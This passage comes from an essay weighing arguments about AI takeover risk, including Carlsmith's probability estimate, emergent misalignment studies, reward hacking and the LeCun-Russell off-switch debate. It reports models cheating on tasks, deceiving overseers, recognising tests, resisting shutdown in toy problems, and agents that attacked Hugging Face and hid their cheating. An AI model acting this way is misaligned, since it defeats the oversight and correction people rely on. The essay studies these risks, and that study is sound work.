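Carlsmith also gives reasons for hope. The systems that score best may pursue the intended objective for its own sake. Developers can search for situations that expose a bad goal, and they may learn to read goals from a model's internal workings. He considers it an open empirical question how often such failures would occur.

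### Yudkowsky and Soares: the default is extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, are much more pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will die. They define a superintelligence as a system that is better than people at almost every mental task.

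They start from the fact that engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it. Training on hard tasks rewards persistence, so it should produce systems that keep pursuing some outcome when they meet obstacles, though not necessarily the outcome developers intended. They again compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from the diet of early humans.

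Yudkowsky and Soares claim that very few of the things a superintelligence might want would be best achieved by a world of free and healthy people, though they don't claim to know what it would want. They also expect it to defeat humanity without claiming to know how, just as someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can predict who will lose but not the moves. They argue that developers would get no second attempt, because developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill them and must then rely on those methods for one that is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe that nobody can reach to repair.

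The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that a system's goal would differ from the intended one to the claim that it would leave no place for people. Evolution did not make humans perfect at spreading their genes, yet most still eat nourishing food and many still raise children. A system that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive, since this would take only a tiny fraction of its available resources. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a distorted form of care could be satisfied by something other than people living as they choose, much as sucralose satisfies a taste for sugar. That is possible, but their argument requires it to be almost certain.

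Their comparison with evolution also leaves out a difference that Carlsmith points to. Chimpanzees did not steer the process that produced humans, whereas AI developers choose the training data, observe the results and try again, at least while their systems are weak enough for mistakes to be survivable.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the classical argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

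| Premise: by 2070 … | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
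| 5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. The two estimates of 40% lower it the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that testing and the threat of liability would deter companies from using doubtful systems. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing all power. He also expected smaller accidents to give warning before premise 4 came true.

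Since the estimates are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result:

| Change to Carlsmith's estimates | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 rises to 100% | 7.9% |
| Premise 3 falls to 10% | 1.3% |
| Premise 3 rises to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 3 rises to 100% | 12.8% |
| Premises 3, 4 and 5 all rise to 100% | 49.4% |

Raising the probability of any one premise cannot bring the total above 13%. Someone who was certain of premises 3, 4 and 5 but kept Carlsmith's other estimates would still put the total at slightly less than half, because he had considerable doubt about whether such systems would exist by 2070 and whether anyone would have a strong reason to build them.

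In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Doubling either of the 40% estimates would be enough for that increase. In the original calculation, his most optimistic and most pessimistic figures gave a range from about 1% to about 40%. He called his central estimate unstable and said it moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

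Multiplying the probabilities of the premises may make the final estimate too low. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and the effect of that hesitation compounds with each premise, so someone who gave all six premises 90% would end up at only 53%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith should ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid a catastrophe. Lifland reports a similar concern from Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to ask how many separate things could go wrong than to treat disaster as one long chain. Carlsmith agrees that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, so he regards the product as a lower bound.

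### Likely, or likely enough to matter

People who accept the classical argument can therefore hold very different views of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster will happen unless humanity refrains from building superintelligence. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the same institute, made a similar argument in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented Carlsmith's work. He pointed out that an estimate of 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will occur by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident.

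Carlsmith concluded that the risk was "disturbingly substantive", although he thought it much more likely than not that humanity would avoid it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, say that the exact force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation, and that for their purposes it only has to lower the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, but that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

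An objection can refute one version of the view without refuting the other. If critics show that some capable systems would not seek power, disaster is not inevitable, and Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason to expect it. The same finding hardly affects an estimate of 5% or 10%, which already assumes that things will probably go well. Carlsmith's 5% is one person's judgement, unlike the one-in-a-million standard for warhead accidents, which engineers could support by testing components. But even if he overestimated the risk a hundredfold, a 1 in 2,000 chance of permanently losing control of the future would be hard to ignore.

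### Whether a clever system would see what people meant

Many readers find Russell's cancer example odd, because a system intelligent enough to run medical trials on all of humanity would surely understand that nobody who asks for a cure wants to be given tumours.

Defenders of the classical argument agree that an advanced AI system would understand what people intend, but they reply that understanding an intention is different from caring about it. People have known for more than a century that natural selection favours those who leave descendants, yet they still use contraception. Carlsmith imagines developers training agents to obtain bananas. Such agents might come to understand exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and might behave well whenever people rewarded them with bananas, while still caring only about bananas. He expects AI systems to understand human wishes, since that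 is part of being capable, but the hard part is to make a system pursue those wishes for their own sake.

Some philosophers think that moral truths would motivate anyone who fully grasped them. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully. It would still be dangerous, whether or not a philosopher would call it fully rational.

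Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the power-seeking argument, answers that this picture doesn't fit the systems people have built. He told GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, answering that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. The goal he gave it was badly specified, but its answer took account of other goals he hadn't mentioned. Language models learn from text about nearly every area of human life, so he sees no reason to assume that a future system would need to be given its goals as a bare formula.

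This is a good reply to Russell's example of a machine that takes instructions literally. Developers have a much easier task if they can give instructions in ordinary language to a system that reads them in context than if they must write down everything they value. It is a weaker reply to the worry about misgeneralised goals. A conversation about an imaginary case shows only what a model will write, and a system with quite different goals could write the same answer. The o3 case shows that a model can reject cheating when someone asks about it and still cheat when a score is at stake.

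The o3 case is also far less extreme than that of a machine that would sacrifice humanity for a faster cure. Thorstad accepts that faulty rewards and misgeneralised goals will persist to some degree, and that some will escape detection. But he objects that no known example comes close to the scale the argument depends on, and that many of the best-known ones come from very simple systems. He also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as developers train systems on a wider range of situations.

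## The view that trained systems can turn dangerous without one fixed goal

In the classical argument, a system has a goal and works out that taking power would serve it. Other researchers, several of them at companies that build AI, expect danger to arise in a less orderly way. Training leaves a model with many tendencies that nobody chose, and one of them could cause harm even if the model never reasons that it needs power to achieve a final goal.

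Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for this view in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes systems more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares them to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so most of his argument concerns whether it would choose to.

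### Amodei's case against two confident answers

Amodei argues that a trained AI system can go wrong without anyone telling it to. He says developers have already seen models deceive and flatter people, develop obsessions and cheat on tasks, although nobody wanted them to. He says training a model is more like growing something than building it. He is responding to people who think that a model trained to follow instructions has no more reason to attack anyone than a robot vacuum cleaner does. He believes Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, holds this view.

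Amodei is just as critical of the claim that training will inevitably produce power-seeking. According to that claim, developers train models on a huge range of tasks, from writing apps to designing drugs, and gaining power helps with many of them, so models learn a general habit of seeking power and keep it in the real world. Amodei calls this a vague argument that its supporters mistake for proof. They assume that a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means serve it, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. This is a fair warning, but it also applies to neat stories about why AI will be safe.

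Amodei still makes a weaker claim, that models behave strangely in many ways and some of this behaviour will be coherent, persistent and destructive. On this view, a system can be dangerous if it combines intelligence, agency, coherence (keeping to one course over a long task) and poor controllability. He considers the combination "both plausible and a recipe for existential danger", whatever causes a particular failure.

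He still describes several scenarios. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel against people. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or come to treat the world as a video game that it wins by eliminating the other players. Training might also leave it with something like paranoia or a violent temperament. Even a desire for power could be a character trait, like that of a villain who enjoys being a mastermind more than anything he could do with the power.

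Amodei puts no number on the risk, and he denies that first principles make disaster inevitable or even probable. His argument doesn't depend on any one story of how AI becomes dangerous, so refuting one barely weakens it. That independence also makes the argument hard to test, because almost any odd behaviour seems to support it. The size of the danger depends on how often odd behaviour is both persistent and destructive, which the essay doesn't estimate.

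In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that governments regulate advanced AI much as they regulate aircraft, with compulsory outside tests for loss of control. He adds that the most powerful systems may eventually look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". He is comparing the scale of the threat and how strict the rules might need to be. Unlike plutonium, though, an AI system could be dangerous because of motives it picked up from human writing.

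### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work on Anthropic's models, explain in *The Persona Selection Model* how a model might pick up such motives. They start with pre-training, which teaches a model to imitate a huge range of characters, including politicians, forum users, murderers in novels and robots in films, because continuing a story requires some representation of what each character knows and wants. In one story that a Claude model completed after pre-training alone, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

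Later training, called post-training, makes one of these characters, a helpful assistant, far more likely to appear. Marks and colleagues call the characters "personas" and think that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them. In their account, each training example acts as evidence, making the model's outputs more like those of any character who would have given that answer.

A made-up calculation shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a model's outputs reflect an honest and competent character with a weight of 90%, a careless one with 9% and a malicious one with 1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, these characters leave a security hole 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. A developer then trains the model on insecure code. Under Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies a character's weight by that character's chance of leaving a hole, and rescaling then makes the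 weights add up to 100%.

| Insecure examples | Honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 25% | 75% |

The malicious character would affect answers on every subject, even though the training covered only code. If users had asked for insecure code, for a security class, for example, all three characters would have supplied it equally often and their weights would not have changed. However, Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, only reweights characters.

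Some of the characters a model can play seem to come from stories about AI. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning, including a line about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example in warnings about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. Because the researchers had introduced the idea of a secret goal, the answer is no evidence that Claude had one, but it suggests that a model draws on such stories when it has to fill in a motive.

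### Bad code and bad character

Much of the evidence for this account comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. They found it in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

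The comparison groups matter more than these rates. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seemed to depend on what the examples implied about their writer, as in the made-up calculation.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions for each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model told a user who needed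 money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or print counterfeit notes. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and developers are less likely to notice them in their data.

Wang and colleagues got the same kind of result when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. They gave the model higher scores when its own answers were wrong, without showing it any bad examples. A score carries much less information than thousands of written answers, so the researchers suspect that training drew on something already in the model. Some of o3-mini's written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona.

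They also examined GPT-4o with a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate patterns. One pattern, which they named "toxic persona", grew stronger in the misaligned versions. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Marks and colleagues note that the same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

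Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four openly available models. Strengthening one pattern at a time produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf identified a group of patterns in a smaller model before any harmful training. Blocking them during that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random group of the same size made no difference. But the block was not specific to misalignment, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. Nadaf also did not reproduce the contrast that best supports the character explanation. Training on insecure code led to misaligned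 answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the same sort of code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the models take on an evil character. They gave fine-tuned models 822 requests from real chatbot users and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each request was from the harmful training data. Answers tended to be less harmful as this distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. When they simply instructed models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero. Rewriting the same training content as code instead of advice roughly halved the effect.

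These results fit better with a change that is strongest near the training topic and fades further away than with a complete switch from a good character to a bad one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found the effect broad but uneven, and could partly predict it from the model's activity before the harmful training. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on written examples, so reinforcement learning may work differently. Amodei's argument holds in either case, because it depends only on bad behaviour spreading, whether or not it spreads through a character. But if developers can predict the spread before they train a model, the model is more controllable than he fears.

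### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point for harmful behaviour than training on insecure code. Models such as o3 already reward hack, and nobody trains a commercial model on insecure code to make it harmful.

In late 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment using its real training environments. Developers told Claude not to cheat but left ways for it to do so. Claude learned to cheat, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that the model "decided it must be a 'bad person'". On this account, cheating against instructions is what a dishonest character would do, so rewarding it made other dishonest behaviour more likely.

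The remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to change the instructions. Anthropic now asks Claude to reward hack whenever it can, because this helps the company understand its training environments. The model may still cheat, but it is no longer disobeying instructions when it does. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act without encouraging bullying as praise for the real thing would.

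Results from other tests are more mixed. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) did find a clear rise in misalignment once models learned to hack, and no rise in training runs where they never learned. Inoculation prompts kept misalignment scores close to those of models that had not hacked.

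*Shallow Beliefs* also tested a different remedy: before the training that led to hacking, a model was trained on documents designed to make it treat reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief when asked directly and even held to it in debate, but the misalignment still spread. A simple version of the character account predicts that it would not, since a model that sees nothing wrong with hacking should not take it as a sign of bad character. Perhaps, as the title suggests, the belief was too shallow to affect what the model learned from the later training. If so, a model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to how training will change it.

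### Would more capable systems become single-minded?

Defenders of the classical argument can accept these experiments and reply that they describe an early stage. In an online discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company successfully trains a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, then trains it heavily on long, difficult tasks. At first the model gathers resources and flatters people in order to be helpful, because both help with these tasks. Checking each time whether these habits are helpful takes computation, so training gradually removes the check, and the habits become goals in their own right.

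Marks and colleagues concede that training can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, since programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from any human games or characters in novels. They expect longer post-training to create more opportunities for this to happen. Companies greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but the three researchers did not get the impression that thinking about characters had become less useful for predicting what models do. They present this as an intuition rather than a measured result.

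One of their experiments hints that the assistant character does not explain everything, because the assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would get a probability puzzle, which it tends to prefer, and tails meant it would be asked to help poison a city's water. They then had the model finish the user's message instead of replying to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and the pattern held across many versions of the test. The model without post-training usually gave the two results about equal chances.

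The classical objection partly applies to Amodei's view because he also expects models to become more coherent as companies train them for longer tasks. A system that kept to one destructive course for weeks would look much like the single-minded agent he considers unrealistic. He can still argue that this course need not involve seeking power, and that nobody can infer the course from theory alone.

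### Defects that developers can fix

Sceptics see the same experiments as reports of software faults. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training the model on just 200 harmless examples. Anthropic stopped cheating from spreading by rewriting an instruction. Ordinary data also seems less hazardous than artificial data. When Wang and colleagues used human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In public use, xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments, but Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes this period as brief.

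A catastrophe would also take much more than one malicious answer. Suppose a harmful plan requires a model to act maliciously at each of 20 steps, and the model has an independent 20% chance of doing so each time. It would complete the plan about once in 100 trillion attempts. If the malicious behaviour instead lasted for the whole task whenever it appeared, the model would complete the plan one time in five, assuming it had the skill. Emergent misalignment experiments mostly measure separate answers, so although they are good evidence of poor control, they are only weak evidence that malicious behaviour persists in the way Amodei's argument requires.

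Amodei answers that developers can fix only the faults they know about. Researchers who fine-tune a model on insecure code know what they have done, but a company's normal training could contain many traps that look obvious only afterwards. He gives the same reply to critics who call tests such as the blackmail experiments artificial. Testing before release may also miss faults, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. In an earlier experiment, a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity so that it no longer registered that it was being tested.

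He also doubts that well-behaved AI systems would reliably restrain a bad one. Companies use similar training methods and may build many systems from a few base models, so the systems could share flaws and fail together. This is a good reason not to count on a quick repair. It doesn't show that an undiscovered fault would be severe, and sceptics can fairly point out that the known faults have been correctable.

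### What this view predicts

If dangerous behaviour comes from learned characters, then the stories in a model's training data should affect how safe it is. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues that supports this. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. The classical argument gives no particular reason to expect this, since a chess robot has the same reason to protect its off switch whether or not it was trained on science fiction.

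The two views also predict different warning signs. Bostrom's superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could win, whereas a model that praises dictators to a stranger gains nothing and alerts its developers. On Amodei's view, failures like this should appear in many forms and do small-scale harm before large-scale harm, so people might get useful warnings. The motives should also be recognisable, such as resentment, ambition or paranoia, and researchers could look for them by comparing a model's internal activity with its activity when it processes human writing. This comparison would not help them find a truly alien goal.

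The character account has its own weakness, because it can be made to fit opposite results. Another commenter in the online discussion argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than wicked, so the account would have fitted just as well if Betley's models had stayed benign. A reply pointed out that nearly every answer in the training examples has a flaw inserted for no apparent reason, which is not how careless programmers usually work. The commenter also asked for predictions made in advance, and that is still a reasonable demand.

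Power-seeking is the hardest case, because a system with a power-hungry character and one that has calculated that power is useful could take the same actions. Researchers could try to tell them apart by training two models on the same tasks but with different stories about AI. If only the model trained on darker stories sought power, that would favour the character account. If both did, the tasks would be the more likely cause, as the classical argument predicts.

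## The view that AI is a tool and the goals are people's

The third position is that AI remains a tool and any harmful goals belong to people. If that is right, AI resembles a nuclear weapon, because the danger comes from whoever controls it.

People give four different arguments for this view. Some argue that machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals, and others that software cannot want anything at all. Some think that agency requires a kind of self-awareness that machines don't have, and others that controlling AI is ordinary work for engineers and institutions. An objection to one of these arguments may not apply to the others, and only some of them depend on what the word "goal" means.

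### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador use evolution to argue that intelligence does not supply its own goals. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, so people tend to assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate go together. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

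Even among clever animals, intelligence and the urge to dominate don't always go together. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They expect people to turn AI into weapons and can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but even then, they write, "the robots will remain under our command".

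The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued much the same in a 2018 book, from which Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* is adapted. He compares the fear of an AI takeover to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize cattle. In his view, an AI designed by people could just as easily think like the shmoos, creatures in an old American comic strip that happily barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

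This is a good reason not to expect ambition or cruelty to come automatically with intelligence. Bostrom would agree, but his argument relied on control being useful for other goals, not on an instinct for dominance. A model that never evolved could still pick up ambition from human writing.

Pinker also objects to stories in which an AI carries out a badly worded wish. He calls them self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine must also be able to rewire brains but unable to understand a simple request. He says that reading people's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence. But his own distinction between thinking and wanting suggests that a machine could understand a wish without sharing it. His point about testing is stronger, but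 it assumes that developers will be careful, as LeCun did when Russell challenged him.

### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun shared the article online in September 2019, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off first, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot's best solution is always to press the button, although nobody gave it a survival instinct.

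The arithmetic works as it did for Omohundro's chess robot. If the coffee is worth 10 points and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off first, pressing the button raises the robot's average score by only 0.1 points. That is still enough reason to press it, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so.

LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives with no safeguards. He gave five replies and conceded something in each.

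| LeCun's reply | What he concedes | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no reason to protect itself | It has a reason until then | Many useful jobs never end |
| Only a very stupid designer would leave safeguards out of the objective | An objective without them would be dangerous | Whether designers can cover every harm |
| Designers can add new terms when the machine behaves badly | They will not foresee everything | Whether the machine would resist the change |
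| Any machine is open to physical attack, even by something far less intelligent | Safeguards in the objective might fail | Whether people could act in time |
| A specialised machine would always beat a general one with similar computing power | People might need a defence against a rogue machine | Whether the defending machine would itself be safe |

LeCun's safeguards work in Russell's toy problem, where any penalty over 0.1 points for pressing the button stops the robot from pressing it. LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but gives no reason to expect anyone to build such cars.

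But the penalty covers only the button. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Designers would need another penalty for the force field, and another for whatever the robot tried next. Richard Mallah, who also took part, said there were too many such caveats to add them all to an objective.

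Zador also doubted that attacking people would be the best plan for a robot that was not all-powerful, because people would retaliate. Russell answered, correctly, that it was the best plan in the problem he had defined. His example refutes the claim that a machine needs a survival instinct to protect itself. But it can't show how often real machines will face a choice like the robot's, which was Zador's point.

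The two sides also drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. To him, this showed that people correct objectives when problems appear. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people, the mistake LeCun thought only stupid designers would make, though he admitted that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset it. The example supports Russell's point that competent people can easily choose a bad objective, and LeCun's that they can correct it. But Facebook's software had no means of opposing the change, so the example is poor evidence that people could correct a system that did have such means.

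By the end, LeCun had accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. He said the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take that risk with humanity's existence.

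One of LeCun's reassurances is out of date. He said that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous, because developers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks and could not depart from what they had learned. Current agents work out new ways to complete a task while they are running.

### Software that wants nothing

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further than LeCun in a 2023 essay, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" (quoted in AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals," he wrote, adding that it will no more come alive than a toaster will (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He described AI as mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

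This view is strongest as a warning about language. Words such as "want" and "decide" suggest a human psychology, and a chatbot can write that it longs for freedom because people have written such things. Anyone who takes those words literally may expect the software to feel resentment or fear death, when it may have no such feelings.

A chess program isn't alive either, but its moves reliably lead towards checkmate, so it has a goal in the minimal sense of steering towards an outcome. A machine without motives can also be dangerous, as when a toaster starts a fire. Andreessen's claim that people control AI is the one that matters for safety, and it doesn't follow from software not being alive.

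Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* presents a more careful version of this view. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers questioning predictions of environmental catastrophe, share Andreessen's doubts about machine motives but don't find them very reassuring. They see little evidence that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were acting of their own volition. But they accept that the agents broke instructions and covered up cheating, and they say that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

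### Who answers for what an agent does

In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, argues that AI is an advanced tool through which people pursue their own purposes. Her reason is that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and machines are not currently capable of this. Harari said in an interview on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", which Margaryan calls an erroneous but increasingly dominant way of thinking.

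Some current agents write a plan before they start and change it when a command fails, which resembles the forethought and self-correction on her list. Margaryan could fairly answer that a written plan doesn't prove intention. But the agent described earlier, which deletes a shop's order history to make the website faster, does the same damage whether or not it intended anything in her sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can call that system an agent while Margaryan denies it because they define the word differently. Her definition matters much more to whether a machine can deserve blame than to whether it is dangerous.

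Her argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the definition. She says that talk of AI as a rival strips agency from people and gives it to machines. She cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs for a more accurate description, in which agency passes to the people who design and control the machines. A company whose product has caused harm would find it convenient to say that the AI had decided to do it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected any such excuse in September 2026, when he called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

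But people can hold a company responsible without calling its product a tool. The law often makes owners pay when their dogs bite someone, even though the owners did not choose the bite. Similarly, OpenAI's managers are answerable for the test because they chose to run it, but they did not choose the attack. Whoever launches a nuclear weapon does choose what it will do, so the comparison with the bomb works well for assigning blame but poorly for explaining control.

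There must also be someone to hold responsible. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compares living with future agents to domesticating animals. He expects many of them to have nobody who controls them or is accountable for what they do. Margaryan's argument gives lawmakers a good reason to prevent this by making sure every agent has an owner. It is less useful if agents end up running on hardware nobody can trace.

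Many people who worry more about the people using AI than about AI itself don't think of it as a mere tool. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries most about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, but Pinker rejects this kind of link between intelligence and motives. Bengio also raised the danger of power-hungry people in the 2019 exchange, while still taking Russell's worry seriously. Evidence that people will misuse AI doesn't suggest that AI agents will stay under control.

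### Control as ordinary work

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor base their version of this view on history and institutions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were nothing like a separate species. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argue that keeping control would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

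Much of their case is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One such mistake involved a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors spotting the illness first. Errors like this are hard to find in complex models, which is one reason institutions hold back. Regulators also react to failures, as when they introduced new curbs on trading after the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010.

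Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They also doubt that greater intelligence would automatically give a system power over people. They present all this as the median outcome, not a certainty. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad people were researching them.

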